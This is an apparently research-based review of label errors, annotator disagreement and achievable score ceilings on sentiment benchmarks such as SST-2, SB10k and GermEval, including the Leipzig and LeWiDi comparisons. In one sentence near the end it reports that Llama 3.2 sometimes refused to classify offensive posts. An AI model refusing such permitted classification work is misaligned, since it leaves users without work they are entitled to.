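| Positive | 367 | 2 | 64 |
| Negative | 5 | 359 | 57 |
| No sentiment | 23 | 8 | 44 |
| Mixed | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| No majority | 15 | 24 | 25 |

This is the closest thing to an audit of SST-2's labels. Of the 872 sentences in the validation set, a majority of the new readers gave 7 (0.8%) the opposite label and 726 (83%) the same label. SST-2 labels the other 139 positive or negative, but most of the new readers did not. Clear errors are therefore rare, and doubtful cases are about twenty times as common.

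The two studies are compatible. Workers who must choose between positive and negative will usually pick the side a mixed sentence leans towards, and averaging the original slider ratings gave the same result. The 97.8% measures how well people predict the gold label in a forced choice, which is easier than agreeing that a sentence has a clear polarity.

Neutral labels were confirmed much less often, in only 44 of 229 cases. More than half of the 229 sentences received a clear positive or negative majority. Potts and Geiger think the comparison favours their labels, and for the neutral class it probably does, because their workers could choose "mixed". But each new label is also a vote by five people, who answered a slightly different question.

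### Label errors in the review datasets

Auditors can't relabel the larger review datasets in full, so they use a model to select which labels to check. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten datasets, including IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews, both in English, but not SST. The labels in both review sets come from the reviewers' own star ratings, not from annotators.

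They trained a simple classifier to predict each review's label without having seen that label. From these predictions they estimated how many labels were wrong, and flagged that number of reviews, starting with those where the classifier most strongly preferred another label. Five crowd workers then read each flagged review, though for Amazon they read only a sample of 1,000. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five supported it. They estimated that 2.9% of the IMDB test set and 3.9% of the Amazon reviews were mislabeled.

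A majority of workers chose a different label for only 173 of the 725 IMDB reviews counted as errors. These clear errors make up 0.7% of the test set. The workers reached no majority on the other 552 reviews, which are either ambiguous or were carelessly checked.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that much of the disagreement in an earlier audit of sentiment labels came from careless checking. Workers in that audit had spent about five seconds on each review, and their agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.13 for IMDB and 0.01 for Amazon. Chong and colleagues repeated the check on the same reviews, but admitted only workers who passed a short test and mixed in questions with known answers to catch those who stopped paying attention. Kappa rose to 0.46 for IMDB and 0.56 for Amazon.

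| Verdict on the flagged reviews | IMDB, first check | IMDB, second check | Amazon, first check | Amazon, second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority for another label | 173 | 183 | 302 | 357 |
| No majority | 552 | 358 | 430 | 153 |
| Original label correct | 585 | 769 | 268 | 490 |

The number of clear IMDB errors hardly changed, but this is partly a coincidence, since only 105 reviews were clear errors in both checks. The number also depends on how well the model picks out likely errors. When Chong and colleagues used stronger language models to pick 1,310 IMDB reviews, the workers found 328 clear errors, or 1.3% of the whole test set. The true figure may be higher, because the workers checked only the reviews the models flagged.

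Some of the errors they found are beyond dispute. One IMDB review ends with "Definitely would recommend" but is labeled negative. An Amazon review complaining that the product is already wearing out and does not match its picture is labeled neutral, presumably because the customer gave it three stars. The customer may have intended that rating, in which case the label is wrong only as a description of the text. Many of the flagged reviews are harder to judge. The experts who reviewed them agreed with one another 79% of the time on a sample of 100.

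### Why annotators disagree

A split vote does not show why people disagreed, and the remedy depends on the reason. The votes in this table are from Potts and Geiger's *DynaSent*, but the explanations are only the most likely ones.

| Sentence | Five votes | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| "I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later." | 4 no sentiment, 1 positive | carelessness |
| "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses." | 3 mixed, 2 negative | vague instructions |
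| "I was very mistaken, it was much more!" | 4 positive, 1 negative | missing context |
| "Prices are basically like garage sale prices." | 3 positive, 1 no sentiment, 1 negative | reasonable difference |

Nothing in the sentence about scheduling is positive, so the odd vote is probably a mistake. Hidden test questions would catch a worker who made many such mistakes. The instructions define "mixed" as having no clear overall sentiment, but they don't specify how far the rudeness must outweigh the food before the sentence becomes negative. A more exact rule would settle that, if somewhat arbitrarily. In the third sentence, "it was much more" could refer to the quality of a meal or to the bill, and the previous sentence of the review would probably show which. The last sentence would remain ambiguous even with clear instructions and the full review if the reviewer never explained whether garage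 sale prices were a bargain or a sign of junk. Giving it a single label would hide the fact that people read it differently.

One way to tell mistakes from real disagreements is to ask the annotators. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained each label they gave and later judged all the explanations for an item, including their own, without having to reach a consensus. A label counted as an error only if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of the reasons for it. Otherwise it counted as legitimate variation, however unusual it was. The method would work for sentiment too, but it is slow and depends on people being willing to admit mistakes.

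Statistical methods are cheaper, but their results depend on what the analyst assumes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) modelled the labels that four people gave to 500 items. Ambiguous items were about nine times as likely to be mislabelled, assuming that each item has one correct label. This result is partly circular, because ambiguity was measured from the annotation patterns. If each annotator is instead assumed to have their own correct answer, most of the disagreement came from stable personal tendencies, like those of the two German annotators, and collecting more labels would not remove it.

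*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 language models and three human coders label the same texts, and found that disagreement was concentrated in the same texts for both groups. Language models do not get tired or hurry to finish, so fatigue cannot explain why they disagreed. Either the texts or the coding rule was ambiguous, and rewriting the rule and labeling the texts again would show which.

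## How disagreement limits the score a model can reach

If readers disagree about a sentence, its gold label depends partly on which of them labeled it. Other annotators would have labeled some sentences differently, and a model cannot predict from the text which ones. The score ceiling is the highest expected score that any predictor could reach from the text alone, given how the gold labels were produced.

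### Deriving the ceiling

Imagine that the makers repeat the labelling many times, each time with new annotators from the same pool. For each item, one label will come up most often. A model has to commit to one answer, so the best it can do is give that label, and it will be right as often as the label comes up. For accuracy, then:

ceiling = the average, over all items, of the probability that the procedure returns the item's likeliest label

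Suppose 70% of people would call a sentence positive and the rest would call it negative. If a single annotator supplies the gold label, the best guess, "positive", is right 70% of the time. If three annotators vote, "positive" wins 78.4% of the time: either all three choose it (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With five annotators, it wins 83.7% of the time.

| Share of people who choose the likelier label | One annotator | Vote of three | Vote of five |
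|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Collecting more votes on a sentence makes it more likely that the majority label will match the more common reading, but it doesn't make the sentence any clearer, and it doesn't help when readers are evenly split.

Most test sets mix clear and doubtful sentences. If a fifth are like the 70% one, the rest are perfectly clear, and three annotators vote on each, the ceiling is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.784, or about 95.7%. With one annotator it would be 94%, and with five it would be about 96.7%.

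In practice nobody knows the true shares, and three votes are poor evidence of them. The 70% sentence gets three identical votes 37% of the time, so it will often look unambiguous. A lower limit for the ceiling is easier to find, because the ceiling must be at least as high as the expected score of any predictor that works from the text. One such predictor is the majority vote of the five workers who relabelled 500 SST-2 test sentences for Nangia and Bowman, which matched 97.8% of the gold labels. With a sampling margin of 1.3 points, SST-2's ceiling is probably no lower than about 96.5%.

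The labelling procedure can even change which label is most likely. When two annotators chose neutral and negative for the same tweet, Mozetič and colleagues recorded it as negative. If 60% of people would call a tweet neutral and 40% negative, both annotators would choose neutral only 36% of the time, and the gold label would be negative in the other 64% of cases. A model that answered neutral, the more popular choice, would therefore usually be scored as wrong.

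The formula applies only to accuracy. To maximize F1, a model may need to choose a less likely label, since finding more of a rare class can outweigh a few false alarms. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) points out that an agreement figure is not enough to determine what score is achievable on another measure, and proposes simulating annotators to find out.

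### Label errors and luck

Label errors lower the ceiling too. Suppose that a software fault flips 2% of the gold labels in a binary test at random. A model that gets every sentence right will then score 98%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% loses credit for some correct answers but gains a little when a flipped label happens to match a mistake:

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.932

If the same fault affected the test set with the 95.7% ceiling, the ceiling would fall to about 93.9%. This calculation applies only to errors that arise after the vote, because careless votes already affect the probabilities behind the 95.7%, and subtracting them would count them twice.

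Annotation errors are rarely random. If annotators often took sarcastic praise at face value, a model that made the same mistake would score higher than one that recognised the sarcasm. Such errors lower the score of a model that reads every text correctly, but they don't lower the highest score a model can reach, because a model can learn to predict them.

Even with perfect labels, a score from a limited number of sentences is partly luck. A model that scores 97% on SST-2's 872 development items (the validation set) gets about 26 of them wrong. The 95% sampling margin is

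1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 872) = 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points either way. Luck also means that a model can score above the ceiling, which is only an expected value. On 872 sentences with a ceiling of 95.7%, the best possible predictor could easily score anything from 94.5% to 96.9%.

Any difference between two models' scores on the same test comes from the sentences that only one of them gets right. Suppose one model alone is right on 14 sentences and the other alone on 6. The gap is 0.9 points, but two equally good models would split 20 such sentences at least this unevenly about 12% of the time.

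A larger test set would make it easier to tell which of two models is better, even if its labels were less accurate. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that, with a fixed number of labels, the best way to find the better of two binary classifiers is to collect one label for each of many items instead of several labels for each of fewer items. SST-2's development set used three ratings for each of 872 sentences. Using the same number of ratings to label 2,616 sentences once each would have been better for ranking two models, although it would have lowered the highest score a model could reach.

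### Why alpha is not a ceiling

Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as if it were the ceiling. For SB10k, that would mean that a model could do no better than 0.39, or no better than the raw agreement behind that figure. The raw agreement can be estimated from the shares of the five labels. Two labels drawn at random would differ with probability

1 − (0.172² + 0.110² + 0.538² + 0.034² + 0.146²) = 0.646

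An alpha of 0.39 implies that the annotators disagreed on 0.61 × 0.646 = 39% of tweets and agreed on about 61%. This estimate uses the shares of the final labels rather than the individual votes, and it counts all disagreements equally. It also includes the full "unknown" share, although some of those tweets got that label only because the three annotators all chose differently. With only the three polarity classes, the same alpha would imply agreement of about 69%.

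A model can score higher than either figure. On the sentence that 70% of annotators call positive, two random annotators agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, but a model that always answers "positive" agrees with a random annotator 70% of the time, because it never gives the minority answer. The same is true of any item on which people differ, unless they split evenly. If the annotators are interchangeable, the highest score a model can reach is therefore at least as high as their agreement rate. Labeling by majority vote usually raises this ceiling further, since a vote gives the more common label more reliably than one person does.

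How far the ceiling lies above the agreement depends on how the disagreement is spread across the tweets. Two simplified cases would both produce agreement of 61%:

| How readers disagree | Ceiling, one annotator | Ceiling, vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Every tweet splits readers 73 to 27 between two labels | 73% | 82% |
| 21% of tweets are clear and the rest split readers evenly between two labels | 61% | 61% |

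Real tweets lie somewhere between these extremes, and alpha does not reveal where.

Dropping the items without a majority raises the ceiling again. Suppose 80 of 100 tweets are clear and the other 20 divide readers evenly between positive, neutral and negative. Three votes on a divided tweet all differ with probability 2/9, so about four of the 20 are labelled "unknown". If those tweets stay in the test, with "unknown" as a fourth possible answer, the ceiling is 85.2%. Without them, it is 89.1%. The other 16 or so divided tweets remain, with labels that are close to arbitrary. The three-class version of SB10k leaves out 1,428 unknown tweets, so its ceiling is probably higher than that of the full corpus, but a score on it applies only to the tweets it keeps.

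### Testing the upper-bound claim

In *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns*, Ranco, Aleksovski and colleagues (2015) argued that agreement between experts sets an upper bound for any automatic sentiment classifier. Ten financial experts had labelled over 100,000 tweets about Dow Jones shares, more than 6,000 of them twice. Mozetič and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2015 paper, then made this bound the main hypothesis of their study of 13 languages. They scored people and classifiers on the same measures, so their results can be used to test the hypothesis.

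| Tweets | Two people, same label | Classifier accuracy | Alpha between people | Alpha of classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68% | 64% | 0.613 | 0.516 |
| Polish | 61% | 63% | 0.571 | 0.528 |
| Dow Jones shares | 75% | 76% | 0.438 | 0.475 |
| German | 50% | 61% | 0.344 | 0.425 |

Eleven of their datasets have an alpha for both the classifier and the annotators, and the classifier's was higher on five of them. Three of those gaps are within or close to the margin of error. A fourth, for Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian tweets, is a poor comparison because all the data on human agreement came from Serbian. The fifth, for German, is hard to dismiss because the classifier's accuracy was 11 points higher than the agreement between annotators.

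Mozetič and colleagues advise against using agreement to estimate achievable performance when alpha is below 0.4, since the problem may then lie in the annotation. This rules out the German result as a counterexample, but it also drops the bound where it fails most clearly. For the Dow Jones tweets, they note that relatively few had been labelled twice and that agreement later rose to 0.482, just above the classifier's score. This is a reasonable defence of that one comparison, but it does not show why agreement should limit a classifier's score.

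*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) argues that a model can agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other. It cites an earlier review that found 20 systems, in six papers, that outperformed human agreement. Its own evidence comes from simulations. In the simplest, each item is a single number, and annotators are more likely to label higher numbers positive. Two simulated annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learned from their labels. On new items, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, but the model agreed with them at 0.35, because it had learned which label was likelier for each item and always gave that one, while the annotators sometimes gave the other.

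Richie and colleagues then made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds for "positive" and hid some information from the model. In 46 of 54 combinations, the model still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. This could well have happened with the two German annotators, who followed different rules. In all eight of the remaining combinations, the model lacked information that the annotators used.

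Older classifiers lacked much of this information. Those in the table relied on counts of words and word pairs, and they fell well short of human agreement on the English tweets. Richie and colleagues suggest that results like this made agreement look like an upper bound. In their simulations, agreement predicted a model's performance, with a correlation of 0.48, but did not limit it. The simulated items are far simpler than tweets, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that agreement is an upper bound.

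### How a model can beat the people who made the labels

Much of a model's advantage over human raters comes from comparing its agreement with a majority to the agreement between two people. This comparison is unfair because two individuals disagree more than an individual and a majority do. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a model and four people rated 168 images. Pairs of people gave the same rating 57.6% of the time, while the model matched the majority on 67.9% of images. Comparing each rater with the average of several people is fairer, and it left the model with a much smaller lead. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.698 with the average of all four people, and each person's had a correlation of 0.587 to 0.657 with the average of the other three.

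Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) applied a related argument to SST-2 in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*. They assume that every sentence has a true label, which nobody can observe. Suppose each rater is right with probability p, and one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. Two raters are then both right at least p² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so p can be no higher than the square root of their agreement rate. SST-2's three raters agree on about 88% of sentences by this measure, which limits their accuracy to 93.9%. StructBERT, a fine-tuned model from 2019, scored 97.1% on the test set, so agreement between raters does not cap a model's score on SST-2 either.

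Xu and colleagues conclude that StructBERT probably outperformed the average rater. They put the probability at no less than 47% or 62%, depending on the calculation. This is weak support, mainly because the test set has only 1,821 sentences. They also assume that when the gold label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as the wrong one. This may fail for irony, where a model and a group of hurried raters could all take the same sentence literally. A "superhuman" score here means only that the model beat one paid rater moving a slider, and a careful reader might do much better.

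A model can also exceed the ceiling if it has information beyond the text. Suppose that one annotator always labels faint praise positive, another always labels it neutral, and each labels half of such tweets. From the text alone, no model can get more than half of these tweets right, but a model given the annotator's identity can get all of them right. Even without names, a model may be able to infer the annotator from a tweet's topic if the two worked on tweets from different months. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of over 110 works, describes stable personal habits of this kind in many labelling tasks. A model that has memorised the test labels through contamination can also exceed the ceiling, because it can reproduce even the arbitrary ones. A score well above a carefully estimated ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect a leak.

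### Scoring against the whole spread of labels

Benchmarks can also record how annotators disagree instead of choosing a single correct answer. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) criticises the usual practice of minimising variation between annotators, because it assumes that there is one true label. If three of five people call a tweet ironic, a benchmark can label it 60% ironic and 40% not ironic. Researchers call this a soft label, and score a model by how closely its predicted probabilities match it.

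Learning with Disagreements, a series of contests for such models, held its third edition in 2025, with fifteen teams. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes four English or multilingual datasets, including one of conversational sarcasm and one of irony in nine languages. One task was to predict each item's soft label, and the other was to predict the label each annotator gave.

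For irony, the soft-label measure was the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If the actual shares are 60% and 40% and the model predicts 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Sarcasm was rated from 1 to 6, so the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far each share has to move along the scale. In one example, someone answers "hi!" with "hi", and four people rated the reply 1, 1, 2 and 3 for sarcasm. A model that put all its probability on 1 would have a distance of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75, compared with 4.25 if it put all its probability on 6.

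For individual annotators, the measure for irony was the share of wrong labels, and the measure for sarcasm was the average error as a fraction of the scale. Lower is better throughout the table. The baseline gives the same typical answer for every item, or for every annotator.

| System | Irony, soft label | Irony, individuals | Sarcasm, soft label | Sarcasm, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (winner) | 0.422 | 0.289 | 0.746 | 0.156 |
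| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.792 | 0.172 |
| BoN Appetit | 0.466 | 0.414 | 0.928 | 0.231 |
| Baseline | 0.518 | 0.316 | 1.170 | 0.239 |
| Random answers | 0.687 | 0.499 | 1.543 | 0.352 |

The winner's predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Predicting individual annotators' labels was even harder. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of these irony labels wrong, and it was the only system significantly better than the baseline, which got 31.6% wrong. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that this task was difficult because it had so many annotators (506).

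Examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped predict that person's labels more than personal details did. Opt-ICL put as many of these examples as possible into its prompt, and its developers found that age, gender and similar details had a negligible effect. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) also predicted each annotator's label from examples, then combined the predictions into a soft label.

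Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, gave the tasks to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, without training it on the data. Averaging ten of its predictions improved the results. They also had a second model grade the reasoning behind each prediction and kept the one with the best grade, but this did not improve the results, although the method works well in mathematics. The ten predictions often included a good one. On the irony training data, always picking the closest would have cut the distance from 0.24 to 0.11 on the team's scale. The grader could not identify the good predictions, perhaps because sound reasoning about a tweet can lead to several different estimates of what other people would say.

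These scores are also limited because a soft label from five people is only a rough estimate of what people in general would say. Five votes on the 70% sentence can produce shares of 60% or 80% but never 70%. A model that correctly predicted 70% would have an average Manhattan distance of about 0.35, not far below the winner's 0.422 for the whole irony dataset. Predicting 80% would lower the distance slightly, to 0.33, because this measure favors the median of the likely results over the true share. The contest also tested systems only on annotators whose labels they had seen in training, so it does not show whether the systems could predict the reactions of new readers.

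### When disagreement is only noise

A more basic objection is that some disagreement is just carelessness, and a model should not get credit for predicting it. An older family of methods treats all disagreement this way. Xu and Jurgens explain that these methods assume one hidden true label per item and estimate how often each annotator departs from it.

Asking annotators the same question twice can help separate noise from real differences between them. To do this, *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends comparing how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other, and found that language researchers very rarely report self-agreement. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence from four language tasks that annotators give inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

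The tweets that Mozetič and colleagues had labelled twice show how much the balance between noise and lasting differences can vary. If disagreement were pure noise, annotators would contradict themselves as often as each other. The German annotators contradicted each other far more often, so most of their disagreement reflected lasting differences between them. With English tweets, annotators changed their own label 22% of the time and differed from someone else 32% of the time, so inconsistency could account for about two thirds of the disagreement. These are rough estimates, because annotators may remember their first answer. Some inconsistency may come from ambiguous tweets rather than carelessness, since a careful annotator may label such a tweet differently on another day.

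Soft labels mix all of this together. One of the four contest datasets was *VariErr NLI*, but the contest used only the labels that the dataset's annotators gave before reviewing their own reasons. The target that systems had to match therefore still included labels that the annotators later rejected.

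## What models score on SST-2 and SB10k

The highest achievable score on SST-2 is probably at least about 96.5%, and fine-tuned models reached that level within six years of the treebank's publication. Progress on SB10k is harder to follow because its labels are less reliable and researchers have scored it with several measures that give different numbers for the same answers.

### SST-2: from 85% to 97%

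The scores below are accuracies on SST-2's test sentences. The last column converts each into a number of errors.

| System | Year | Accuracy | Errors in 1,821 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treebank's own model | 2013 | 85.4% | 266 |
| BERT | 2019 | 94.9% | 93 |
| BigBird | 2019 | 95.6% | 80 |
| StructBERT | 2019 | 97.1% | 53 |

Nangia and Bowman reported the figures for BERT and for BigBird, a variant of BERT fine-tuned jointly on several tasks. StructBERT came within 0.7 points of the 97.8% achieved by a majority vote of five people. That gap is smaller than the human figure's margin of error of 1.3 points, so SST-2 could no longer show whether people were better than the best models at predicting its labels. StructBERT would need another 53 correct answers for a perfect score, and readers probably disagree about many of those 53 sentences.

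Nangia and Bowman also fine-tuned BERT on small parts of the training set.

| Training examples | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 88.1% |
| 1,000 | 90.4% |
| 5,000 | 92.0% |
| about 67,000 | 94.9% |

With 500 examples, BERT beat the treebank's own model, which had learned from every labelled phrase. Most of GLUE's training items are fragments, so a random 500 would include only about 50 full sentences. BERT must therefore have learned most of what it needed for SST-2 during pretraining on general text. Training on the remaining labels still cut its error rate from 11.9% to 5.1%. Some of that gain could come from reading difficult sentences better and some from learning how the treebank's workers used the slider, but the accuracy figures can't separate the two.

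The models of 2025 and 2026 have little room left to improve on SST-2, but it still appears as one test among many. Promptzl's *Benchmark*, part of the documentation for a software library, includes it among 15 datasets for comparing models without fine-tuning. Each model gets one negative and one positive example and has to continue the pattern with the right word. In this kind of test, Qwen2.5-32B scored 96.3% on Amazon reviews with two labels but 48.7% on a dataset of emotions. A model evidently no longer needs fine-tuning to do well at classifying reviews as positive or negative.

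### SB10k: the same number for two different results

Cieliebak and colleagues published the first SB10k scores for two systems. One was a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that used features such as short word sequences and lists of emotional words. The other was a neural network trained in three stages. It first learned numerical representations of German words from 300 million unlabelled tweets, then trained on 40 million tweets with emoticons as rough labels, and finally on nine tenths of SB10k.

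The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The macro-F1 column is calculated from the three class scores.

| System | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Mean of positive and negative | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 66.2 | 47.8 | 81.3 | 57.0 | 65.1 |
| Network | 71.5 | 58.7 | 81.2 | 65.1 | 70.5 |

The network outscores the SVM by 8.1 points on the mean of positive and negative F1 and by 5.4 points on macro-F1. Comparing the network's score on the first measure with the SVM's score on the second would hide this lead, because both are 65.1. The lead is largest on negative tweets, the rarest class, and there is none on neutral tweets.

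A third measure, micro-F1, is common in later work on German. It adds up the correct and incorrect answers for all classes before calculating a single F1. If every text has one gold label and the model gives one answer, micro-F1 equals accuracy. A program that always answers "neutral" therefore gets a micro-F1 of about 66 on SB10k's three classes. A later system with a micro-F1 of 72 would not be a meaningful improvement on the network's macro-F1 of 70.5, since it would score only about six points above that program.

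The studies also use different test tweets. Cieliebak and colleagues tested on a random tenth of the corpus, Nielsen and colleagues on 1,024 tweets, and Klähn and colleagues on a later copy that includes the text of the tweets. A trend line from 2017 to the present would mix these results, so it is safer to compare systems within one study.

### The Leipzig comparison

Klähn and two colleagues at Leipzig University tested five word lists, two ready-made fine-tuned models and a range of zero-shot models on eleven German sentiment datasets. Three of the datasets, including SB10k, came from social media, and four came from customer reviews. The other four contained literary and historical texts, such as speeches from Lessing's plays and stock-market reports from 1872 to 1930.

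To compare results across datasets, the team divided each model's micro-F1 by the best published score for that dataset. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average, at about 97% of the best published scores. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were close behind, followed by several models with only 8 or 9 billion parameters. A model with 337 million parameters averaged about 84%, though it was built for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The team gave it each text with the statements "The sentiment is positive", "The sentiment is neutral" and "The sentiment is negative", and used the statement it rated most likely to follow as its answer. The word lists scored much lower.

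The 97% figure is generous. For three of the literary and historical datasets, the best published score did not come from a fine-tuned BERT-type model, so it was probably easier to match. Most of the review datasets had only two labels because the team left out three-star reviews, and nearly every method scored very highly on them. On tweets, the best fine-tuned models scored higher than every zero-shot model.

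The widest gap discussed between zero-shot and fine-tuned models is on GermEval 2017, a set of social media posts about the railway company Deutsche Bahn. Llama-3.1-70B, the best zero-shot model there, scored 63.7% on the 2,566 test posts. That is 75% of the published record for a fine-tuned model, which was 85.1%.

Klähn and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made fine-tuned models had an unfair advantage on tweets and reviews, since their training data overlapped with the test datasets. They also could not reproduce the published scores of the German model by Guhr and colleagues, partly because they could not reconstruct the original test sets.

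### Why a fine-tuned model can beat a larger one

GermEval's labels record only sentiment towards Deutsche Bahn, as Pfister and Hotho (2024) explain in *SuperGLEBer*, a suite of 29 German tests that includes GermEval. The invented post "Holidays at last! Our train leaves at nine." would therefore be labelled neutral, because its writer is obviously happy but expresses no opinion of the railway. A fine-tuned model can learn this rule from the thousands of labelled posts it is trained on. Klähn and colleagues used one standard prompt for all eleven datasets, so it probably did not mention the railway. If it did not, a zero-shot model that answered "positive" would have correctly answered the question in the prompt but been marked wrong.

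The 2017 network's results show how much such habits can matter even when the labels have the same names. Cieliebak and colleagues trained it once on SB10k and once on Mozetič and colleagues' larger collection of German tweets, then tested both versions on both corpora and on a third corpus, DAI, which has 1,800 tweets. Each score is the mean of the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes.

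| Training tweets | Tested on SB10k | Tested on the larger corpus | Tested on DAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB10k | 65.1 | 47.3 | 60.6 |
| The larger corpus | 61.1 | 59.8 | 58.4 |

The version trained on SB10k scored 12.5 points lower than the other version on the larger corpus, but slightly higher on DAI, which neither had trained on, so it was not simply worse at German. Differences in the tweets' topics and dates may explain part of the gap, but the annotators had also labelled the two corpora differently. When the version trained on the larger corpus was tested on SB10k, F1 fell most for neutral tweets, by 10.5 points, and hardly changed for negative ones. This suggests that the two groups of annotators used different criteria for "neutral".

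A model can outscore people by learning the labellers' habits. One GLUE task asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Nangia and Bowman's workers matched 80.4% of the labels after seeing 20 examples, and BERT matched 89.3% after training on 364,000. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that fitted the supplied labels. When they kept only the pairs on which all five workers agreed, BERT's lead shrank from 8.9 points to 3.1. BERT also scored below the workers when it had only 500 or 1,000 training examples. BERT is unlikely to have understood the questions better than the workers did, so much of its lead probably came from labelling conventions that they had no chance to learn. On SST-2, by contrast, people beat BERT after seeing only 20 examples, so the SST-2 labels seem to contain fewer unstated conventions.

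A second possible explanation is that fine-tuning improves a model's grasp of the language. The Leipzig results count against this as a general explanation. The ready-made fine-tuned models lost much of their accuracy on historical and literary German, while the better zero-shot models were more consistent. If fine-tuning on tweets and reviews had taught a model to read German opinions better in general, more of the benefit should have carried over. However, the unfamiliar vocabulary of old texts may also have contributed to the drop. The fine-tuned record on GermEval came from work that had also adapted its models with unlabelled data, which may have familiarised them with how customers write about trains.

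*Exploring the Limits of LLMs for German Text Classification* offers a tighter comparison, because Leitner and Rehm (2025) tested prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same model families. They used 13 tasks, such as finding toxic comments or classifying the topic of a tweet. None was a polarity task. The prompts defined each category, and in one condition they also included eight examples of each. Fine-tuning gave the best result on every task. These are macro-F1 scores:

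| Task and model | Definitions only | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, Llama 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Toxic comments, Teuken | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Topic of tweet, Llama 3.2 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Llama 3.2 is unlikely to have learned much German from a few thousand labelled posts. More plausibly, it learned how often each label occurs, how the annotators separated the labels and what form the answer should take. The definitions in the prompt did not have the same effect, so one more sentence about the railway might not have closed the GermEval gap. But these models had only about 3 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of a definition.

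Prompts also cause errors unrelated to reading. When Leitner and Rehm tested EuroLLM without examples, it gave the requested one-word answer only 79% of the time. Llama 3.2 sometimes refused to classify offensive posts. In tests by Klähn and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B failed to give a valid answer for most texts, although a version with additional German training did well. Format problems probably do not explain the GermEval gap, however, because Llama-3.1-70B gave invalid answers on only four of the eleven datasets. They also do not explain Teuken's weak results on toxic comments, since about 99% of its answers without examples were single words.

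GermEval's unusual rule is probably the main reason for the 21-point gap, but measuring how much it contributes would require running the same model with and without the rule in its prompt. The size of the gap is also specific to its time, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and the strongest models of 2026 are much better at following detailed instructions.

Size alone matters less once every model has been fine-tuned. Wunderle, Pfister and Hotho (2025), in *Die SuperGLEBer at GermEval 2025 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned 38 models with 100 million to 9 billion parameters in nearly the same way. ModernGBERT 1B, trained only on German, came first or second on six of the eight new tasks, ahead of models up to nine times its size. Those tasks included detecting compliments and calls to action, but not three-class sentiment classification.

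### A leak or an easy test?

Nielsen and colleagues had reason to suspect contamination in SST-5. For their ScandEval suite, they fine-tuned encoders (models like BERT) on 1,024 examples and gave generative models 12 examples in the prompt. Across sentiment tests in six languages, the generative models did substantially better than the encoders only on the English test, which is based on SST-5.

Nielsen and colleagues suggested two explanations. SST-5 could be much easier than the other tests, or its answers could have leaked into the models' training data. The model OLMo did very well on SST-5, and its developers trained it on Dolma, an open collection of text that includes FLAN. FLAN is a collection of tasks for training models to follow instructions, and SST-5 is one of those tasks. Nielsen and colleagues called leakage possible and asked others to investigate.

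An easy test should help encoders too, so ease alone does not explain why generative models gained more. It would if "easy" meant that the labels match ordinary usage, because a model could then need only 12 examples where other datasets require more. The leakage explanation is also incomplete, because FLAN might include a dataset's training items but not its test items. Even then, a model trained on thousands of SST-5 examples has in effect been fine-tuned for the task, whatever the prompt contains. A milder leak is also possible, because the sentences come from film reviews on the web, and a model's training data could include them alongside the critic's verdict.

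SB10k is less exposed because its original release had links in place of the tweets' text, so that release could not have given a model the text and labels together. Later copies include both. Klähn and colleagues note that public test sets often end up in training data, and Leitner and Rehm say the same could be true of the datasets they used, because developers disclose too little about their models' training data.

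Anyone can check OLMo directly by searching Dolma for the test sentences and seeing whether labels accompany them. For models with secret training data, researchers could collect new film-review sentences and have people label them with the treebank's slider. If generative models lost their lead over encoders on the new sentences, leakage would be the better explanation, whereas if they kept it, the test was probably easy for them.

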